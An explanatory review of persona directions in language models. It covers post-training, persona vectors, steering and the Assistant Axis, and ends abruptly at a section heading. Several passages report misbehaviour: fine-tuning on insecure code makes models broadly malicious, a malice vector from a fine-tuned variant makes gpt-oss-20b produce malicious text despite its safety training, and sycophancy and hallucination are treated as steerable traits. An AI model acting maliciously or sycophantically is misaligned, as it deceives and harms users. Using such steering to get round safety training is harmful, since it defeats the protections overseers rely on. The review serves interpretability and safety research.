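# Persona directions in language models and what post-training changes

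## Base models, chat models and directions in activation space

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. Everyday chatbots begin as such networks and then go through more training, after which they answer questions, stay polite and say that they are an AI when asked. Researchers call this default character the Assistant. More broadly, a persona is any character or behavioural disposition that a model can express, though authors use the word loosely.

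Some researchers look for personas as directions in the space of a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Others compare a model before and after post-training to find out what post-training added. Both kinds of work provide evidence about how much of the Assistant persona post-training builds and how much it selects from what the model had already learned.

### From base model to chat model

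In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a huge body of text, mostly from the web, through the network and adjust its weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later training, compares two models' responses to the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations, a deadline in a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on Llama 3.1, also named Bush but added only the dates of his two terms.

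Post-training turns a base model into a chat model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text to prompts x paired with good responses y. Training maximises the sum of log π(y | x) over these pairs, where π is the model. Developers normally leave the prompt out of the calculation so that the model learns to produce responses and not prompts. A person or, more often now, another model writes the responses.

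Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgement about which response is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on these judgements to score responses, then train the language model to produce responses that score higher. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

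The newest stage is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The model generates a response y to a problem x, a program checks the answer, and training maximises the expected reward R(x, y). Because the responses come from the model, reinforcement learning can only reward what the model already does at least occasionally, whereas supervised fine-tuning can train it on text it would never have written.

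The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs and about ten thousand prompts for the last stage. The order of stages can vary. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, alternated between supervised and reinforcement learning stages, and some recent recipes train several specialist models and then distil them into one. A chat model is therefore the product of a pipeline that differs from lab to lab, and a plain comparison with its base model measures the combined effect of all the stages without showing which stage caused which change.

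The network still works by predicting the next token. To make it hold a conversation, developers use a chat template, which joins the exchange into one string and puts special marker tokens around each turn. The string starts with a system turn containing standing instructions (in Lambert's example, to talk like a pirate), followed by user and assistant turns. The last marker opens a turn for the Assistant, which in this sense is just the speaker of whatever text follows that marker. The model then fills in the turn token by token until it produces the marker that closes it.

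### The residual stream and directions in it

For each token, the network keeps a running vector that researchers call the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, it holds 768 numbers per token, the figure that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses, and newer models have several thousand. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) writes this as

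h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + F_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and F_ℓ is that layer's computation. One part of the layer, attention, fetches information from earlier tokens; the other part works on the token's own vector. Because layers add and do not overwrite, the final vector is the token's starting embedding plus everything the layers have written since.

That vector is a point in a space with 768 axes. A single axis seldom means anything to a human reader, but a direction that combines many axes sometimes does. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) starts with the classic example, which comes from word vectors. "King" minus "queen" is roughly the same as "man" minus "woman", as though the same step led from male to female whatever the starting word.

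The most common way to find such a direction in a modern model is to subtract two averages. To find a direction for truth, Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, ran true and false statements through a model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt. They then subtracted the mean over the false statements from the mean over the true ones. This cancels most of what the two sets share, ideally leaving the difference between true and false. Persona research uses much the same method, with characters or traits in place of statements.

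Researchers mostly use two calculations to work with a direction v. The projection of an activation h onto v, h·v / ‖v‖, measures how far h extends along v, and researchers interpret it as the amount of v's concept present at the token h comes from. The cosine similarity of two vectors, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), compares their directions regardless of length. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the projection is 3 and the cosine similarity is 0.6.

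In a space with d dimensions, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity within about 1/√d of zero (0.036 for d = 768). A similarity of 0.3 is therefore well beyond chance, although it would be weak in two dimensions. This comparison is only rough because real activations are not random draws. A similarity near zero is unremarkable because, as Lee and colleagues point out, unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular anyway.

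Not every concept has a direction. Language models represent the days of the week on something like a circle. Even when a concept has a direction, finding it can depend on how the researcher defines the concept. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear readouts for "black stone" against "white stone" reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while readouts for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is meaningful only for a stated model, layer, concept and dataset. Their warning is useful for loosely defined concepts such as "sycophantic" or "assistant-like".

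Principal component analysis finds directions without any labels. It starts with a set of activation vectors, such as those for a few hundred characters, and subtracts their average. The first principal component is the direction along which the resulting points spread out most, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of the variation that its component accounts for. If three components account for most of the variation, three numbers are nearly enough to place any character in the collection. The axes may change if the researcher chooses different characters. The researcher also has to interpret each axis by looking at which characters sit at either end.

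### Reading a direction and testing it

A network might make no use of a direction even if it perfectly separates true statements from false ones, because information can be present in the residual stream as a by-product. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how a trained readout, or probe, can also score well by memorising which words belong to which label. Researchers detect this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and check whether the probe still scores well.

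To show that a direction causes behaviour, one has to interfere with it. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text,

h̃ = h + λv,

and watching what happens to the output. Du and colleagues used λ = 1 and λ = −1 on their truth direction to push a model's verdict on a statement from "FALSE" to "TRUE" and back. The opposite test removes the component along v and checks whether the behaviour goes with it. Steering has its own weak spot, since a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model somehow. A convincing experiment therefore also tries random vectors of the same length. And success shows that the direction *can* drive the behaviour. Whether the model ordinarily relies on it is a slightly different matter, and removal speaks to that more directly.

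Sparse autoencoders can find directions without the researcher first choosing a concept to look for, as the methods above require. They rely on the idea of superposition, which is that a network can give separate directions to far more concepts than it has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time. This is possible because a 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 exactly perpendicular directions but vastly more nearly perpendicular ones. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network meant to recover the concept directions. It rewrites each activation as h ≈ b + Σ f_j d_j, where b is a constant, the d_j are learned directions, and the strengths f_j are never negative and nearly all zero. Each learned element is called a latent, and a researcher guesses its meaning from the texts on which it is active. A crosscoder does the same for two models at once. The guesses can be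 wrong, and the latents themselves can vary between training runs. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which only about 30% of latents matched between large sparse autoencoders that differed only in random seed. The paper's own autoencoders, with just 15 latents, matched at 93%.

### Three things post-training might do

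To say that post-training "builds" the Assistant, or that it "selects" it, runs together at least three claims.

Post-training might create a representation that the base model lacked. For example, a chat model asked for its name gives a product name, which its developer may well have chosen after collecting the pretraining text. If so, a base model trained on that text is very unlikely to have represented itself under that name.

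Post-training might instead change when, or how strongly, an existing representation is active. For example, suppose a model answers "I am an AI". Its pretraining text included many fictional robots and, in recent years, many chatbot transcripts, so the base model can very likely represent a machine speaker, and does so when a story includes one. Post-training may simply make that representation active at the start of every assistant turn. The persona selection model, the view that pretraining teaches a model many characters and post-training elicits and refines one of them, is mostly a claim about this kind of change.

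Post-training might also combine existing representations in a new way. Lambert imagines a user panicking about a presentation the next day, and a reply that offers sympathy, then a short plan for rehearsing. Sympathy is common in forums and plans are common in handbooks, but a speaker who reliably goes from one to the other may be new.

Behaviour alone will rarely show whether post-training created a new representation, changed when or how strongly an existing one is active, or combined existing ones. A chat model could produce the same words, "I am an AI", in each case. Measurements inside the base and chat models are more informative. If the representation is new, there should be a direction that works in the chat model and has no counterpart in the base model. If only the timing or strength has changed, one direction should work for both models, with different projections on the same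 prompts. If existing representations have been combined, they should be active together where they were not before. However, the sum of two directions is itself a direction, so a method that returns single vectors may report a new mixture as a new concept.

Research outside the study of personas gives some support to each claim. Du and colleagues trained a truth probe on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and applied it to the chat version. It scored 95.9% on statements about cities, compared with 94.7% for a probe trained on the chat model's own activations, and steering transferred equally well, so the truth direction survived post-training. The directions they found for refusing requests differed considerably between the two models. This is consistent with post-training creating a new refusal direction but doesn't prove it, because base models seldom refuse, and a direction computed from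 harmful and harmless prompts may track something else in them. The team also copied activations between the two models while they judged facts. Copying from base to chat nearly always worked, while copying from chat to base often failed. They infer that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and adds some new ones.

Venhoff and colleagues tested how much of a reasoning model's advantage comes from mechanisms its base model already has. They had the base model solve mathematics problems and steered it with a handful of vectors for steps such as checking a result, using signals from the reasoning model to decide when to steer. They then measured how much of the accuracy gap between the two models this closed. For Qwen2.5-32B on a set of school mathematics problems, steering raised accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5%, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. For four reasoning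 models trained purely by reinforcement learning, steering the base model on only 5 to 12% of tokens closed about 76% of the gap on average, while random vectors of the same length made the base model worse. For four models fine-tuned on another model's solutions, the average was 11%. Venhoff and colleagues interpret these results to mean that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model *when* to use existing mechanisms, while imitation installs new ones. The 76% is strong evidence for the claim about reinforcement learning, but the 11% is weaker evidence for the claim about imitation because, as they concede, it could also mean that their search for vectors failed.

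A toy experiment provides similar evidence about reinforcement learning. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three versions of a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems, one by working forwards, one by working backwards, and one by either method at random. All three reached about 80% on short problems. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the single-method models stalled at roughly 60% and 50%, while the model with both methods passed 95%, chiefly because it had learned which method suited which problem. Reinforcement learning produced no new method. However, the experiment covers only one artificial task, and its "base" model was already instruction-tuned.

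Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills it already has. A model that can do f and g learns to do f(g(x)), which they count as a new skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also see models get better at chaining steps, but they consider this an improvement in existing abilities. The two groups disagree partly about what counts as "new".

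Many studies have proposed that fine-tuning mainly repurposes existing capabilities, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) write in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that conclusive evidence "remains elusive". Whether the pattern extends to character is a separate question. The amount of training may also matter. Lambert has long described post-training as elicitation, which means drawing out what a base model already contains, but he now expects that description to hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek R1's reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the total for pretraining its base model, and developers have since greatly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning.

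## Persona vectors for single traits

A persona vector is a direction for one character trait, such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The vector is a model's average activation when its answers express the trait minus its average activation when they express the opposite. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *Where is the Mind?*, a philosophical paper by Beckmann and Butlin (2026), reports that Chen's team used two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The team focused on malice (which this literature labels "evil"), sycophancy and hallucination, and also extracted vectors for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour.

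### From a description to a vector

Building a persona vector starts with a description of the trait in words. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used this method on a small chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. For each trait, they had another model, Claude Haiku 3.5, write five pairs of opposing system prompts and 40 questions. In one pair for empathy, the first prompt asked for deep understanding and genuine care, and the second asked for detachment and attention to facts only. One question was how to support a close friend who had just lost their job. The chat model answered each question under all ten prompts, which produced 400 answers per trait.

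Chat models do not always play along, particularly when a prompt tells them to be unpleasant. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, therefore scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it expressed the trait. Karny and colleagues kept answers to the positive prompts only if they scored above 50, and answers to the negative prompts only if they scored below 50. They averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of each remaining answer, then averaged over the answers in each group. The persona vector is

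v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻),

where h⁺ and h⁻ are the averaged activations of answers that do and do not express the trait. Each layer has its own v, and researchers usually pick the layer that works best. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, extracted their vectors with half of the 40 questions and tested them on the other half.

Suppose a model's activation at each token had only two numbers. If its sycophantic answers average (3, 1) and its candid ones average (1, 0), the difference is v = (2, 1), which has length √5, or about 2.24. A new answer with activation h = (1, 2) projects onto v at (1×2 + 2×1)/√5 ≈ 1.79. The candid average projects to 0.89 and the sycophantic average to 3.13, so the new answer lies 40% of the way from candid to sycophantic. Steering with a coefficient of 1 turns h into (3, 3), which projects to 4.02. This overshoots the sycophantic average because a coefficient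 of 1 adds the whole gap between the two groups, wherever the activation started. An activation of (0, 4) would also project to 1.79, because the projection doesn't measure differences at right angles to v.

### Monitoring, steering and screening

Karny and colleagues used their vectors to predict how a chatbot would behave before anyone had talked to it. They projected the last token of a system prompt onto eight trait vectors. To check this method, they had Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait, requesting the trait at five levels of intensity, and measured how much of the variation in the projections those levels explained. The levels explained 73 to 90% for toxicity, empathy and three other traits, about 56% for sycophancy, and 34% for hallucination. These figures may be slightly too high, since the team chose the layer using the same prompts. They also show only that the projection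 tracks the intensity requested in the prompt, not how the chatbot then behaves. In a study with 80 people who designed their own chatbots, the team found that participants misjudged eleven of fifteen traits, but it used the projection itself to decide which judgements were correct.

Steering tests a vector more directly. Feng and colleagues extracted vectors for both poles of each of the Big Five, the dimensions that personality psychologists use most (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). A judge model then scored the steered answers from 0 to 100. Some of the scores were:

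| Trait | Coefficient −1 | 0 (unsteered) | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Steering with persona vectors can gradually raise or lower how outgoing or nervous a model is. Dependability and calmness start near the top of the scale, so steering can only lower them. Self-interest hardly changes, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

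According to Beckmann and Butlin, Chen's team showed that persona vectors can also be used to predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. These include emergent misalignment, in which training on data such as insecure code makes a model malicious in general. Beckmann and Butlin say this could work because a common lightweight form of fine-tuning can amount to adding a fixed vector b to the residual stream. If b equals αv, where v is the persona vector, the training has the same effect as steering with coefficient α.

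Preventative steering is meant to protect a model while it trains on bad data. It adds the trait vector during fine-tuning, so that fitting the data requires less of the same shift in the weights. In the experiments of *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), fine-tuning on trait-laden data without steering raised trait expression from 4–34% to 89–100%. Preventative steering kept the text coherent but suppressed only part of the trait. Steering the original models against the trait while they generated text brought expression below 6%, with coherence above 89% in every case but one (hallucination in a Llama model, where coherence fell to 40%). This was a much easier task because those models had never trained on the bad data. The study also found that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal, so suppressing a trait can change how a model handles harmful requests.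 In these runs, the side effect mostly improved safety, except for sycophancy in Llama.

Reinforcement learning can reward only behavior a model already produces, so *VSPO* (2026) uses steering to make a desired trait appear more often during training. The training can then make the trait persist after steering stops.

Screening applies the same projection to training texts before anyone trains on them. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested this on two sets of training texts that presented the same seven false facts in different ways. Training on one of the sets led to misaligned behaviour. The paper projected both sets onto eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B, which had perfectly separated held-out examples of their traits. Only sycophancy was reliably higher in the harmful set for all seven facts. Dishonesty was higher for four and manipulativeness for three. Evil was lower in the harmful set,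 so screening for it would have favoured the harmful texts. This kind of screening also cannot detect any trait whose direction is not included.

### A trait, a style or a prompt?

Subtracting one average from another keeps everything that differs between the two groups of answers. Sycophantic answers may also be warmer and more excitable than candid ones, and the model produced them under a different instruction. The judge's filter does not remove these differences. One of the formality contrasts in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs drafting a professional email about quarterly performance with texting a friend about how the quarter went. These also differ in genre, audience and probably length. Karny and colleagues found a similar problem when they read their vectors. Shorter system prompts gave larger projections than longer ones with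 equivalent content, and the readings were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that vectors extracted from prompts meant to bring out a style often lost much of their effect when applied to summaries and emails. This suggests that the vectors captured more than the trait itself. Traits that shape a whole text were the easiest to steer, and traits that are unconventional or show only in particular places were the hardest. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) found that the individual neurons associated with a trait vary with the situation. The largest such differences within a single trait were of the same order as the differences between distinct personalities.

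Trait words are broad. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) sorted "evil" answers from a model still in pretraining into four kinds that the psychologist Roy Baumeister distinguished: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, attacks on people who challenge one's ego, and harm in the name of an ideal. The last two were rare, so a vector extracted from such answers is mostly an average of the first two and would be poorly suited to detecting harm done for an ideal. When the vector's geometry changed during training, so did the mix of kinds.

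More than one direction can steer the same trait. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not extracted for sycophancy. The best of these reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model, although their cosine similarity to the purpose-built vector was low. The two kinds of vector may still act through the same mechanism later in the model. Either way, a vector's success at steering does not show that it is the only representation of the trait.

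Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, tested how far reading a trait and steering it go together. They had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, from Tony Soprano to Hermione Granger, and give a short explanation with every answer. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character that did not name them. The researchers then put each description into a system prompt, asked ten general questions and recorded the activations. Instead of subtracting averages, they used linear regression to find the direction w that best predicts a trait score s from an activation a:

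s = w·a + b + error.

These directions detect traits well. The researchers tested them on adjectives that psychologists associate with one end or the other of a trait, and the directions separated the two sets cleanly, most clearly in the middle and late layers. The directions had come from character descriptions, so this tested whether they generalise.

To test steering, they gave the model ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked it to pick the five that fitted it best. As the coefficient rose, the best of their vectors moved the choice in jumps from all introverted statements to all extraverted ones. Vectors computed from the last token of the prompt did not steer reliably. When the system prompt described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any strength they tried. They also saw little change in open-ended answers, though they judged this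 by reading the outputs rather than scoring them.

These failures do not directly apply to persona vectors in the usual sense, because a direction that predicts a score well may differ from the one along which activations move when behaviour changes. Frising and Balcells also added their vector only at the last input token, whereas Feng and colleagues steered during generation. The model can draw on a character description at every token it writes, which may be why the description worked better than the vector. Still, the study shows that a direction can predict a score accurately without giving control over the behaviour.

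Other evidence suggests that adding a fixed vector to the activations is a poor substitute for a prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared steering methods on the persona vectors data at a strength that kept coherence at 80 out of 100. Mean-difference vectors scored 46.1 for trait expression in Llama-3.2-3B, 49.8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 in Qwen2.5-7B. A method designed to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations scored 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2 in the same models. Part of the gap comes from how the vector is computed, since other fixed vectors scored up to 79.3 and 89.0 in the two Llama models.

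Feng and colleagues report a much better result for simple vectors. On an outside benchmark of Big Five behaviour, their vectors scored 9.60 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 9.61 for fine-tuning and 9.43 for the best prompting method. The benchmark uses situational questions about the trait, similar to the setting the vectors came from. Steering seems to work well on such questions and less well on tasks that differ more from them.

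### What models express, suppress and resist

How well steering works also depends on how post-training affected the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, extracted vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight chat models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They steered with coefficients from 0 to 2.5 and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. A trait is intractable if it starts below 70 and barely changes with steering, or if the model will not produce the examples needed to extract a vector.

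| Domain | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17 traits) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| General character (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Primary-school teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic work (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The natural traits seem to suit the Assistant's role. All nine agentic traits, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, are natural in both models, and so are patience and gentleness in teaching. A psychologist who had not seen the results marked seven of the 17 clinician traits as desirable. Six of those are natural in both models, while none of the ten undesirable ones are. Steering had its largest effects on traits that developers try to train out or at least don't encourage. Hyperbole ranked first in both models. Impoliteness and hallucination were also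 in the top five for Qwen, and sycophancy was in the top five for gpt-oss.

The natural traits may still have working directions, since a trait that already scores 95 can gain only five points. In Feng and colleagues' data, steering in the opposite direction lowered calmness from 96.1 to 54.8 and dependability from 93.5 to 68.9, so traits of this kind do respond to their vectors. Zeng and colleagues did not systematically try negative coefficients. Their labels also depend mostly on the model's ordinary behaviour. The unsteered score and whether the model refuses to give examples together predicted the label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that the audit includes no random vectors of the same length for comparison, and that gpt-oss-20b was the judge, including of its own answers.

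Zeng and colleagues could not extract a malice vector directly from gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write any malicious examples to average. They instead extracted one from a public variant of the model that had been fine-tuned to put completing tasks ahead of honesty and consent. When they added this vector to the original model, its average score for evil reached 61.6. The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 100, so most answers must have scored near one end or the other. When the model did refuse, the refusal appeared in its written reasoning, which identified the response as becoming harmful and then changed course.

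The original model had never undergone the variant's fine-tuning, yet adding one vector was enough to make it produce broadly malicious text. The ability to produce such text must therefore have survived the safety training meant to discourage it, and at least part of what that training added was a habit of checking. The original model may not have its own "evil" direction in the same place, though. The variant may have acquired a vector that happens to push the original the same way, and without random vectors for comparison it is hard to say how specific the effect is.

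### Angles and sums

If traits were fully separate, their vectors would be orthogonal and one could adjust each trait without affecting the others. Feng and colleagues describe their vectors as approximately orthogonal, and Frising and Balcells say much the same of their regression directions. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) concludes instead that trait directions are "neither orthogonal nor independent", with agreeableness and openness among the overlapping pairs. Its method singles out pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees, which is far more overlap than expected by chance.

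The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, partly because Feng and colleagues' own measurements include exceptions. Opposite poles of a trait point in strongly opposed directions, as expected, but nervous and careless have a positive similarity, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as clumsy. The method also affects how similar two trait directions are, since regression tends to discount directions that vary for many other reasons, while subtracting averages keeps whatever the two traits share.

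The part that trait vectors share also contributes to the steering effect. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* found that steering became substantially weaker when all the trait directions were forced to be exactly perpendicular, so its final method separates only the pairs that overlap most. A vector for agreeableness apparently also represents something more general, possibly distance from the default Assistant, which the Assistant Axis measures.

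*Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) represents a persona with several directions instead of one. Its method finds a direction that predicts the persona, removes that direction from the activations, and repeats the search on what remains. If a single direction held all the information about the persona, the second search would find nothing. The directions together define a subspace, and researchers can weaken the persona by intervening on all of them at once.

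Trait vectors can be added and subtracted even when they overlap. When Feng and colleagues added the vectors for outgoing and compassionate, the model scored high on both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting compassionate from outgoing kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. They measured these traits with a standard questionnaire rewritten as scenarios, so the results reflect how the model responded to situations rather than how it described itself. However, they tested only a few combinations, which they selected themselves.

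Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at the maximum coefficient. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither fell more than 20 points below its score when steered alone, destructive if both fell by more than 20 points, and dominant if one trait persisted and suppressed the other.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
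|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

Just over a third of the pairs combined cleanly. Zeng and colleagues conclude that natural traits act as anchors, because every collapse involved two steerable traits. Only three pairs consisted of two natural traits, so the evidence for anchoring comes mainly from the 48 mixed pairs. Some of the 40 collapses may instead have happened because the combined push was too strong. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length add up to a push about 1.4 times as long as either, and each was already at the maximum. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* also found that trait expression and coherence get worse as more vectors are added, and none of the combination methods it compared avoided this.

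### Do personas share their circuitry?

A single vector can change a model's manner in answers about medicine, politics and dinner guests. The vector is too small to contain all of that behaviour, so most of it must come from the rest of the network. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that persona vectors act as gateways, selecting among routes already present in the network's weights. They also offer a stronger hypothesis, that personas largely share the same circuitry and a few directions account for their differences. One reason they give is that a network of fixed size can represent more characters if the characters share parts.

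They base the hypothesis on two findings about directions that keep their role when the persona changes. Gilg and colleagues found a direction that tracks how much a model favours a task. In the default Assistant, it is strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. Under the malicious persona, the same direction becomes strongly active for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction for true and false that likewise follows whichever persona is speaking. In both cases, the model seems to use the same representation for every character, but what activates it depends on the character.

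*Many Are My Names* (2026) gives the hypothesis qualified support. It used sparse autoencoders and found that role-play personas keep, to varying degrees, a core of latents associated with the Assistant's identity and traits. Through successive layers, the personas diverge from the Assistant by adding latents for role immersion and for the particular character's content. The shared core fits the hypothesis, but the added content fits less well because knowing what a particular character would talk about probably takes more than a few directions.

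*Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks* (2026) presents a contrary view. It found that inputs for different personas activate consistently different neurons, and it used those patterns to prune a model down to a subnetwork for each persona, without further training. For opposed personas, it chose what to prune to make the two subnetworks as separate as possible. This shows that a small part of the network can be enough to produce a persona, but not that the intact model keeps its personas separate, because a method that looks for separate subnetworks may find them even where the model ordinarily uses shared components. A sharper test would disable the components one persona depends on and measure how much the others weaken.

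## The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how models represent whole characters, including the default Assistant, rather than single traits such as sycophancy. They had three chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play hundreds of roles, compared the activations, and found a direction that roughly measures how far a model has moved from its default character. They used this direction to track models through long conversations and to keep them closer to that default.

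### A space of characters

The team used Claude Sonnet 4 to help draw up 275 roles, including editor, gamer, ghost and hive, and to write five system prompts for each. Under every prompt, the model being studied answered the same 240 questions, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The team collected another 1,200 answers from the default Assistant by asking the same questions under four system prompts that requested normal behaviour, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no system prompt.

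A judge model then checked how fully the model played its role in each answer. Sometimes the model took on the role fully and never mentioned being an AI, sometimes it showed some of the role but still called itself an AI, and sometimes it declined the role altogether. The team averaged activations over tokens and answers, separately for full and partial role-play, and required at least ten answers for each average. One role could therefore yield two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot".

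A role vector is a plain average, not a difference like a persona vector. The team ran principal component analysis on the role vectors at each model's middle layer and called the space spanned by the components "persona space".

| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variance | Traits among the most similar to the default Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | calm, methodical, structuralist |
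| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | pensive, educational, meticulous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | strategic, patient, diplomatic |

In Gemma and Qwen, a few numbers are nearly enough to tell hundreds of characters apart. But each character is represented by an average over as many as 1,200 answers, which cancels most of what any single answer was about. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, persona space accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses. Some of the variation within persona space may also reflect content, since a chef talks about food more than a lawyer does.

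The first principal component is very similar in all three models. The roles' positions along it have a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models, with bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The later components match less well. In Qwen and Llama, the second component runs from collective beings, such as a swarm, to individuals, such as a teenager, while in Gemma it runs from informal to systematic roles. Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to those of the other two models.

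The team repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. The first component again ran from traits one would expect of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) to traits that developers discourage (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

### Where the Assistant lies

The principal components came from the role vectors alone, so the default Assistant did not have to be extreme on any of them. Lu and colleagues projected its mean activation onto the top ten components and expressed each position on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme roles at the two ends. The Assistant was extreme only on the first component, where it was 0.03 from an end. On the other nine, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The roles most similar to the Assistant include a generalist in all three models. The least similar include fools, zealots and narcissists in Gemma and Llama, and poets, pirates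 and leviathans in Qwen.

The design of the experiment may have made the first component more prominent. Many roles contributed two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", which differ in whether the model still calls itself an AI. Qwen's 463 vectors came from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles contributed both kinds. Such pairs are bound to make the vectors vary a good deal in closeness to the Assistant. The trait analysis contained no such pairs and still produced a similar first component, so the pairs are probably not the whole explanation.

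The Assistant Axis itself is not a principal component. It is a contrast vector, calculated at each layer as

a = mean(h_Assistant) − mean(h_roles),

where h_Assistant stands for the activations of default answers and h_roles for the vectors of fully played roles. Such a vector exists in any model, because two averages nearly always differ. Its agreement with the first principal component is more informative, since that component is the direction along which characters vary most. The cosine similarity between the two is above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models.

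A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This is a close match in a space with thousands of dimensions, but about half of the contrast vector's squared length lies outside the first component. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found a weaker match of about 0.52 when they computed a first component from 88 traits in smaller models.

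The match can also fail, as it did in Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3. There, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest, and the default Assistant was not at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the contrast vector for other models. The original abstract of *The Assistant Axis* described the axis as the leading component of persona space, but the conference version's abstract does not.

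### Steering along the axis

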